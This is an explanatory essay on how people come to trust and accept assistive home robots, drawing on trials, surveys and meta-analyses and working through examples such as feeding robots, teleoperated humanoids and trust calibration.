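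Suppose Maria can no longer lift a fork and is choosing between two feeding robots. One decides when to bring each bite and takes 20 seconds per bite, but one bite in ten comes at a bad moment, such as while she is speaking. The other waits for her command and takes 30 seconds per bite, but only one bite in a hundred comes at a bad moment.

| For a meal of 40 bites | Robot decides | Maria commands |
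|---|---|---|
| Time | 13.3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Badly timed bites | 4 | 0.4 |

The robot that decides saves her 6.7 minutes but gives her 3.6 more badly timed bites. If each badly timed bite bothers her more than another 1.9 minutes at the table, she should choose the slower robot. Someone at risk of choking would choose the slower robot at once. An engineer who measured only meal length would conclude that the faster robot was better.

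Maria also knows things the robot doesn't, such as that she is about to laugh or that she wants the potato before it gets cold. A better prediction program might infer some of this, but for now she can often tell the robot with one small movement.

Her commands make the robot easier to predict, too. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that a person watching an assistive arm may not be able to tell whether it is about to hand her a cup or set it down. If she gave the command, she knows which to expect. Hobbit, by contrast, left its dock for reasons its users didn't understand.

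Maria may also value making the decision herself. Someone whose carers choose when she gets up, washes and goes to bed may not want a machine to choose when she chews. This is different from distrust, because she could trust the autonomous robot completely, and its timing could be perfect, and she could still want the slower one.

Giving a feeding arm each command takes effort, however, and a person who tires easily may be glad to stop halfway through a meal. Pressing a button 40 times also distracts the user from the people at the table. The best arrangement may be to let the user change the level of automation during the meal, and to automate difficult physical steps, such as getting a fork into a grape, while letting the user decide when to take each bite.

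### NEO and the person operating it

NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, so renting is cheaper for the first 40 months. People in the New Hampshire project said help at home costs nearly $6,000 a month, about twelve times NEO's rent, but that comparison matters only if the robot can replace much of that help.

It is not clear that NEO can do household chores by itself. Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. O'Brien reports that humanoids are far from useful in most homes, and that one that tripped and fell could hurt a person with limited mobility.

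1X has remote operators take over tasks that NEO cannot yet do. Henry Evans also relied on teleoperation, but to regain control of things in his own home, whereas NEO's owner gives some of that control to a stranger. The stranger may do a task such as folding laundry better than she could by steering the robot herself, but also sees her laundry.

Remote operators also make it harder for the owner to calibrate her trust. Suppose a robot succeeds at 60% of chores by itself and at 95% with an operator, and operators handle half the chores. She sees an average success rate of 77.5%. If she can't tell which chores the operator handled, she will expect roughly that rate every time. When no operator is available, she will overtrust the robot, expecting a success rate about 17.5 percentage points too high. She would be much like a participant in a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls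 a robot that people believe is acting by itself. A light that showed when an operator was in control would let her learn the two rates separately.

To limit the loss of privacy, the New Hampshire researchers had their system process images and sound inside the home and then delete them, keeping only a text record of commands and the robot's activity. Even so, one couple decided that cameras were not appropriate in private rooms, so the team used motion and door sensors there. A remote operator can't work from such sensors. To load a dishwasher, for example, the operator has to see the kitchen, and will also see anyone who walks into it.

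Privacy with a teleoperated robot therefore depends on rules about access. An owner would want to know whether an operator can connect without her permission, which rooms are off limits, and who can watch the recordings later. A company could blur people's faces or require her to approve each session. She can see some protections working, such as a light that comes on, but has to trust the company about others. Her visitors and her home carer have not agreed to anything, and someone with dementia may not remember that a person can control the robot remotely.

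Strict limits can also deprive Maria of help when she needs it most. If she bans operators from the bathroom and falls there, the robot may be the only thing in the house that could have shown somebody what had happened. Some people seem to find a remote human reassuring. In a 130-week study of autonomous robots in ten older people's apartments, the researchers found that remote supervision increased acceptance. But people might welcome someone supervising the robot and still refuse to let that person use its hands to tidy their bedroom.

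### What a robot's looks promise

Edsinger says that Stretch looks practical, and that if a robot shows up looking like a humanoid, "that expectation's going to be set so high". He has a commercial reason to say so, since he sells Stretch, which looks like a coat hanger, for nearly $30,000, but some experiments support him. Pagliarani and colleagues cite research in which people were less disappointed by a robot, and judged it more favourably, when they started with low expectations. They also cite experiments which found that exposure to fictional robots raises people's expectations of real ones.

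Attractive design can also raise trust without any evidence that the robot works. Cuteness makes robot faces seem more trustworthy, and in a caregiving study, one brief encounter with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. Pagliarani and colleagues call this kind of trust "borrowed, not earned". They note that softness alone doesn't guarantee gentle forces or safe recovery from a fault.

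People tend to see robots with faces more positively, according to *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*. A face, mouth and eyes can make a robot more enjoyable and make people more inclined to use it, although a robot that looks too human can cause discomfort or fear. Findings on national preferences are inconsistent. In one study, people in the United States liked humanlike robots more than people in Japan did, but in another, Americans preferred machinelike robots and South Koreans preferred humanlike ones.

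Low expectations can also do harm, because people who expect little of a robot use it less and don't discover what it can do. To illustrate this with Guo and Yang's model, described earlier, suppose a humanoid's looks give Maria an initial trust of 0.80 (*a* = 8, *b* = 2), and a plain robot's looks give her 0.30 (*a* = 3, *b* = 7). Each robot then succeeds at 40 of 50 tasks, and she weights a success by 1 and a failure by 3.

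| | Trust at first sight | Trust after 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Plain robot | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The gap between the two robots shrinks from 50 points to 6, so looks matter much less once Maria has experience. This fits what Begum's team found. But if she only uses robots that she trusts above 0.50, she will never give the plain one its 50 tasks, and her trust in it will stay at 0.30. The model also leaves out disappointment. It predicts that she will always trust the humanoid slightly more if both robots perform equally well, whereas in the experiments people favoured the robot they had expected less of.

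The homes in New Hampshire are weak evidence that looks don't matter to people in general. One caregiver said it "doesn't matter what it looks like" if the robot does its job, but anyone who couldn't stand the sight of it would not have volunteered. In the laboratory's earlier focus groups, people had named humanlike features among the things that would affect acceptance. The Marquises' robot, Robbie, also has a name and googly eyes on its screen, so it isn't faceless. Appearance seems to affect whether people let a robot into their home more than whether they keep it.

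If so, designers have to make a robot appealing enough to try without suggesting abilities it lacks. Eyes on a screen may be a reasonable compromise for a robot that talks. Five-fingered hands are riskier, because people know what hands can do and will expect the robot to manage a button or a wine glass.

### Meeting the robot's limits first

People mostly learn a machine's limits by accident. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of drivers of partly automated cars, who find out what the car can't do when it fails during their first few drives. In October 2026 they proposed *capability onboarding* for robots, structured first sessions in which people experience the robot's limits before using it unsupervised.

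For Maria, a session might begin with the robot fetching a cup from the kitchen counter in daylight. A trainer would then dim the lights, put the cup behind a kettle and let her watch the robot fail. Before each attempt, she would estimate the robot's chance of success. The trainer could compare her estimates with the robot's measured success rate for that task and show her more of whatever she had misjudged. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend reporting overestimates and underestimates separately, since they can cancel out in an average, as they did with Maria's two-task robot. They also recommend recording what people do in the same session, such as how often they step in.

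The New Hampshire team similarly invited couples to its laboratory and showed them what the robot could do for them. This probably helped calm people who found the robot intimidating, but a demonstration of successes doesn't show people the failures that would reduce overtrust.

Nobody has yet shown that capability onboarding improves calibration in homes, and a few hours may not be enough. Ten attempts are too few to judge a robot's reliability, so the trainer would also have to tell people the measured rates. A failure that happens once in 500 attempts will almost never occur during a session. The trainer could stage such a failure, as long as she said it was staged. Otherwise she would mislead Maria in the same way as the robot arm that dropped bottles on purpose in Chen's simulations.

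What people learn can also go out of date, after a software update or when a worn gripper starts to slip. Pagliarani and colleagues worry especially about people whose confidence grows over many uneventful handovers while the hardware deteriorates. Short repeat sessions after major updates or repairs would help, though companies may be reluctant to keep reminding customers what their product can't do.

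With a robot like NEO, the sessions would have to include the same chore done with and without an operator, because the robot's reliability differs between the two. With a robot like Robbie, the caregiver may need the session more than the person with dementia, who could forget it by the next day. Before leaving for a mahjong game, she would want to have seen what the robot does if her husband ignores the lunch reminder, goes outside or doesn't get up.

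## What surveys and pooled studies say about trust and acceptance

To learn what people generally expect of robots, researchers use surveys and *meta-analyses*, which average the results of separate studies. These cover far more people than the trials in homes and hospitals, but most participants had much less contact with a robot than Hobbit's users did.

### What goes with trust in a robot

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, collected 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010. Ten papers had usable correlations between trust and some other factor, and 11 had usable experiments. The researchers sorted the factors into those to do with the robot, the person and the environment:

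| Factor | Examples | Correlation with trust | Effect size in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, overall | | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Robot's performance | Reliability, false alarms | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's attributes | Personality, human likeness, how close it comes | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Environment | The task, the team | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Person | Abilities, personality, attitudes | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Performance had the strongest link with trust, with a correlation of 0.34. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so differences in performance account for about 12% of the differences in people's trust.

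That share depends on which robots the researchers chose. If every robot in a study succeeds 95% of the time, performance can't explain why one person trusts it more than another does. The studies also disagreed widely. Chance differences between samples account for only about 3% of the variation in the correlations between performance and trust. If the published variance is correct, at least one of these correlations must have been negative, meaning that people trusted better-performing robots less.

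The experiments roughly match the correlations in the table for performance but not for attributes. For performance, the effect size of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, close to the table's 0.34. For attributes, the effect size of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, far above the table's 0.03. A robot's looks and manner may affect trust mainly when an experimenter makes them very different from one condition to another. However, only two experiments tested performance, while eight tested attributes.

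The evidence on people's own characteristics is weaker still. It includes two experiments, one with an effect of almost zero and one with a large effect of −0.88. Their weighted average is −0.02, so the second experiment must have counted for only about 3% of the total. Hancock and colleagues warn that their result does not show that human characteristics are unimportant.

They also describe SWORD, a military robot that went to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to work safely. Malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. The person who ended the Hobbit trial early also objected to unexplained movements.

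In *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), Hancock and colleagues updated their analysis. They kept the three groups of factors, renaming "environment" to "context", and identified individual factors in each group that significantly affect trust. The main change is in the human group, for which they had found little evidence ten years earlier. The 2011 ranking partly reflected what researchers had chosen to study, and few had studied people's characteristics, so the change need not mean that these characteristics had begun to matter more.

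### The Almere model: where trust enters

The Almere model, made for older people and social robots, addresses whether trust leads people to use a robot. *Assessing acceptance of assistive social robots by aging adults* (Heerink, 2010) began by testing UTAUT, the general model of technology acceptance, on a cat-like robot called iCat and a character on a screen. On average, UTAUT explained only 47% of the variation in older people's intention to use them.

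Heerink then added five factors, including trust, and tested the new model four times with 188 people in total. Each number in the table shows how many standard deviations intention rises when a factor rises by one standard deviation and the other factors with numbers stay the same.

| Factor | What it covers | Link to intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | Whether the robot would help | 0.43 |
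| Perceived ease of use | Whether it takes little effort | 0.35 |
| Attitude | Whether using it is a good idea | 0.33 |
| Perceived enjoyment | Whether it is pleasant to use | 0.13 |
| Social influence | What other people would think | −0.12, not significant |
| Trust | Whether the person would trust and follow its advice | 0.003, not significant |
| Perceived adaptivity | Whether it adjusts to changing needs | Through usefulness |
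| Anxiety | Unease about using it | Through usefulness and ease of use |
| Perceived sociability | Whether it has social skills | Through enjoyment |
| Social presence | Whether it feels like being with somebody | Through enjoyment |
| Facilitating conditions | Knowledge and practical support | None; may affect use itself |

In all four tests, trust predicted how sociable people found the robot but did not directly predict their intention to use it, so Heerink dropped the direct path. People who found it sociable enjoyed it more, people who enjoyed it found it easier to use, and those who found it easy were more willing to use it. Multiplying the coefficients along all the routes from trust to intention gives about 0.10, less than a quarter of the coefficient for the direct path from usefulness to intention.

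People who trusted a robot may still have been keener to use it than people who distrusted it, despite the missing path. The calculation compares people with the same attitude to the robot who find it equally useful, easy to use and enjoyable. Trust and attitude were correlated (0.51), so attitude may already include some of trust's influence. Heerink also suggests that stronger factors could have hidden a direct effect.

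The score combines trust with intended compliance, because one question asked whether people would trust the robot's advice and another asked whether they would follow it. Neither question would show whether Maria would send a robot to fetch her heart tablets.

The final model also needs a test on new data. The original version fitted the answers poorly, so Heerink looked for extra links that would improve the fit and added four, including one from attitude to trust. The fit index rose from 0.79 to 0.96, but Heerink calculated this improvement from the same 188 people's answers used to choose the links. People answered all the questions at about the same time, so their answers can't show whether a good attitude produces trust or the reverse.

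Kraus, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Beliefs and Trust for the Intention to Use*, argue that predicting people's decisions about robots requires considering trust as well as usability. Their online study of 400 people supports the idea that trust in a particular service robot starts from general trust in service robots. A trust score from a first meeting may therefore mostly reflect how much a person trusts robots in general.

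Kadylak, Bayles and Rogers (2021) surveyed older adults online for *Exploring Social and Assistive Domestic Robots for Older Adults*. Respondents rated robots with more social abilities as both more trustworthy and more acceptable. A friendly manner could raise each rating separately, so even a strong correlation between trust and acceptance would not show that one causes the other.

### From intention to use

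In the two Heerink tests that recorded how long people used the system, those with a stronger intention to use it used it more. *Assessing acceptance of assistive social agent technology by older adults* (2010), the article that introduced the model, reports that the model explained 59–79% of the variation in intention and 49–59% of the variation in use. In the thesis, pooling the two tests that recorded use lowered the figure for use to 29%.

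Intention to use a robot is easier to predict than minutes of use because it comes from the same questionnaire as the factors that predict it. Someone who has just agreed that using the robot is a good idea will probably also say she intends to use it. Minutes of use also depend on things such as naps, visitors and flat batteries.

The same two tests show that people's intention to use a system can differ even when their trust is nearly the same. In one, 30 people could use iCat through a touch screen in a public setting. In the other, 30 people had Steffie, an on-screen character that gives guidance, on their home computers. Average trust was 3.6 out of 5 for iCat and 3.7 for Steffie, but average intention to use was 3.2 for iCat and 4.1 for Steffie. Heerink suggests that having the program at home made it more inviting. The two systems also did different jobs, which may explain part of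 the difference.

### Shopping, bathing and three generations

Surveys can also cover tasks that few robots can yet do. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra, 2026) reports an online survey of 235 adults, most of them living in or around Lisbon. The questionnaire combined the Almere model's factors with two standard lists of daily activities.

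In a survey of the general public, people were much more willing to accept a robot's help with housekeeping, shopping, transport, meals and medication than with bathing, dressing, using the toilet or eating. People who can feed themselves may judge a feeding robot differently from someone who has to wait for a carer to feed her, because she is comparing the robot with the wait.

Emotional trust was well below perceived usefulness in every generation. This fits the idea that people can want a robot to help with the shopping without feeling close to it. It does not show that people trust robots too little, because the researchers did not compare the answers with how any actual robot performed.

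Generation Z reported more fear, discomfort and intimidation than Generation X and the Baby Boomers. The older groups were more pragmatic, particularly about help they might need as they aged. This may have been because they were thinking about their own care, while younger participants were imagining a robot looking after their grandparents. The researchers selected participants to suit the study rather than at random, and they warn against applying the results to Portugal as a whole.

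### Thirteen papers on older people's acceptance

*Technology Acceptance of Socially Assistive Robots Among Older Adults* (2024) pooled 13 papers and found an average acceptance score of 3.68. On a five-point scale, which is common in this research, that is somewhat above the midpoint of 3. The average doesn't measure what share of older people would use a robot or how long they would keep using it.

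The meta-analysis compared how strongly eight factors were related to acceptance:

| Strength | Factors |
|---|---|
| Strong | Education |
| Moderate | Ease of use, usefulness, experience with technology, attitude to technology, enjoyment, convenience |
| Weak | Anxiety |

Trust is not on the ranked list. Hancock and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.25 as medium and one of 0.40 or more as large. Correlations of 0.25 and 0.40 explain about 6% and 16% of the variation, so even a factor with a "strong" relationship can leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

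Trust gets similarly little attention in reviews of interviews. Sirizi, Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions to Support Healthy Aging-in-Place*, found eight themes in 17 interview-based and similar studies of older people and their carers. Reliability and safety were among them, but trust was not a theme of its own. People who say that a robot has to be safe may be talking about trust, or they may only be stating a requirement.

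The weak result for anxiety could be due to who takes part in the studies. Heerink noted that older people who felt very anxious about new technology were unlikely to volunteer, so studies are likely to miss people whom fear stops from using a robot. If the true correlation between anxiety and acceptance were −0.50, but volunteers' anxiety varied only half as much as everybody's, a study of volunteers would find a correlation of about −0.28. Anxiety would then seem to explain 8% of the variation in acceptance instead of 25%.

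### What counts as fear

*Exploring fear in human-robot interaction* (2025) reviewed 49 studies with 6,670 older participants in 16 countries. It sorted their fears into seven kinds:

- loss of privacy and autonomy
- doubts about trust and reliability
- emotional and ethical discomfort
- difficulty using the robot
- becoming dependent on it
- unfamiliar technology
- the *uncanny valley*, the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost but not quite human

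The review included only studies that dealt with fear, anxiety, discomfort or other negative reactions, and left out those that looked only at positive reactions such as trust and enjoyment. It can therefore show what kinds of fear exist but not how common they are, and the total of 6,670 is not a count of frightened people. In the survey before the Hobbit trial, only 7% of older people found the idea of a robot at home frightening.

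"Fear" also covers several different problems here. A woman who can't find the right button has a usability problem and may not be afraid at all. Another may object to having a camera in her bedroom. The review links gradual exposure, designing robots together with older people, and making a robot's behaviour easier to understand with better acceptance. Gradual exposure could help someone who startles when the robot moves, but it would not resolve an objection to the camera, for which a lens cover would be more useful.

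### Do older people trust robots less?

Some evidence supports the common assumption that older adults trust technology less. Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, cite research in which older adults were more likely to use a language of distrust about technology in society. But older adults usually also differ from younger people in experience, health and living situation, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

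Suppose trust depends only on experience with technology, and averages 7 out of 10 among experienced people and 5 among everyone else. If 80% of 30-year-olds and 30% of 80-year-olds are experienced, the younger group averages 6.6 and the older group 5.6. A survey would find a one-point gap between the two age groups, even though age itself had no effect on trust.

But experience does not always make people keener. Steffie's more experienced users spent less time with it, probably because it was meant to help people who found computers difficult. In *Assimilation of socially assistive robots by older adults* (Zafrani, Nimrod and colleagues, 2024), 19 people aged 75 to 97 had Gymmy, a robot that leads exercises, at home for six weeks. Nine became "Fans", who enjoyed and trusted the robot, and seven of them had no earlier experience or knowledge of robotics. The other ten, the "Skeptics", did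 not want to keep using it.

The Fans were also slightly older, averaging 82.9 years, compared with about 79.4 for the Skeptics, as implied by the averages for the whole group. With so few people, the gap could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that trust falls with age. Heerink also found no sign that age changed how strongly usefulness or ease of use affected intention. Those tests compared older people with one another and were too small to detect a modest effect.

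Health can change how much a robot's failure would harm someone without changing how much they trust the robot. The fear review notes that younger people might regard a malfunction as a minor annoyance, while older people see a medication error or a failed emergency call as a serious threat. In the earlier example, a failed fetch of heart tablets meant a loss of 40, and the robot was worth using above 80% reliability. For a frailer person who would lose 90, it would be worth using only above 90%. If she and her granddaughter both believed the robot succeeds 85% of the time, she could sensibly refuse it while her granddaughter uses it.

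Poor health can also make a robot more useful, but people may not think they need one. In Heerink's early experiments, older people often said they had no use for a robot because they could still remember a lot, though most of them had mild dementia. They became willing to try the robot when they heard they could switch off functions they did not yet need. A questionnaire given before that explanation would have recorded a refusal that had little to do with trust.

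The effect of living situation is harder to separate from that of other factors. People who live alone may have more use for company or an emergency call, while people in care homes can ask staff for help. Gul and colleagues found that studies of older people's trust mostly took place in laboratories, and that many involved healthy people without age-related disabilities. Such studies cannot show how much trust depends on disability or on who people live with.

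These results don't support a general rule that older people trust robots less. The Portuguese survey found more fear among younger people, though its questions were about imagined care robots. To test the rule fairly, researchers would give older and younger people the same robot and task, match the two groups for experience and health, and measure what people expected of the robot separately from whether they used it.

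### Videos, first meetings and nothing at stake

In the four tests of the Almere model, 88 of the 188 people watched videos of a robot and 30 used a character on a screen. Only 70 people, or 37%, were in the same room as a robot. That probably matters, because social presence increased enjoyment only in the two tests with a physical robot. The evacuation experiments also found a difference, as people who took part on a computer followed a robot less readily than people in a smoky corridor did.

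A single session also misses changes in the other direction. Hancock and colleagues found that researchers had measured trust almost entirely by asking people once, after a specific interaction. In Zafrani's study, even the Skeptics thought better of socially assistive robots after six weeks than before, though they did not like the one they had. A survey at the start would have underestimated both groups' later opinions, and one at the end would have overestimated how many people wanted to keep the robot. The participants had unlimited technical support, which may have improved their opinions.

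People who answer a questionnaire about a video have nothing to lose if they misjudge the robot. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction* points out that researchers often define trust as making oneself vulnerable but then overlook the vulnerability. If nobody in a study depends on the robot, a trust rating of 6 out of 7 may reflect a good first impression more than trust. This may also help explain why trust had so little effect in the Almere tests, where people mostly talked to iCat, watched a film or clicked on a screen.

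Gul and colleagues found no standard way to measure older people's trust in robots. They propose combining what people say with objective measures, and note that researchers have not thoroughly explored predictability and dependability. Users of the Hobbit robot could not tell a scheduled patrol from a fault, so they might have rated it very differently on a questionnaire about predictability than on one about advice.

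### Does research on calibrated trust measure trust?

Adding measures of behaviour creates a different problem if researchers then treat the behaviour as trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticise research on AI programs that advise people for doing this, and much of their criticism applies to robots. They argue that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different ideas that researchers measure in largely the same way. A typical experiment varies how good the advice is and counts how often people follow it. Maria's neighbour knows how reliable the robot is but can easily fetch her own tablets, so by that count she would appear to trust it too little.

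Benk and Sokol also object that calibration requires a right answer to compare trust with. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks a program which of two paths to take. The program recommends the left path, correctly saying it is shorter. The path has no trees, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures her head. She was right to believe the program about the distance, but that doesn't settle whether she made a good decision. She might have done better to wait for the fog to clear or to turn back.

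A problem is *small-world* if the options and possible outcomes are known, and *large-world* if people are still working out what they want and what could happen. Fetching a box of tablets is close to a small-world problem, because only one box is correct. Deciding whether a man with dementia should keep living at home with a robot's help is a large-world problem, because his family may not agree on what would count as success, and living with the robot could change what he wants.

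Trusting a machine is only one way to deal with uncertainty. People also adopt rules and routines or proceed in small steps, often so that they don't have to judge each case. Maria could decide never to send the robot for tablets, or she could start with magazines and see how it goes. Either would protect her fairly well even if she didn't know how reliable the robot was.

Benk and Sokol argue that a more exact theory of when people should rely on a machine, with a value for each outcome, works only once the decision problem is settled. The arithmetic about the heart tablets has the same limit. It assumes Maria knows that a failure would be four times as bad for her as a success would be good, and she may have no such figure for becoming dependent on a robot.

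Benk and Sokol accept that calibrating trust is useful for well-defined problems, but they object to using it for every kind of decision. Many of an assistive robot's tasks are well defined, such as bringing a cup, docking or sounding a reminder at eight o'clock. For these tasks, researchers can compare a person's estimates of how often the robot will succeed with its measured success rate, as in capability onboarding. They can separately record whether the person uses the robot and what alternatives she has.

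Their criticism of measurement is a good reason to distinguish trust from reliance. If researchers measured only behaviour, the people who poured orange juice into a plant at a faulty robot's request would seem to have trusted it, although they had rated it less trustworthy.

Trust can also help predict what people will do when their circumstances change. Suppose Maria and her friend Rosa both send a robot for their tablets every morning. Maria thinks it succeeds 95% of the time. Rosa thinks it succeeds 60% of the time, but she can't get out of bed and has nobody else to ask. They use the robot equally often, but if a carer starts coming at eight, Rosa will probably stop using it, and Maria may well carry on.
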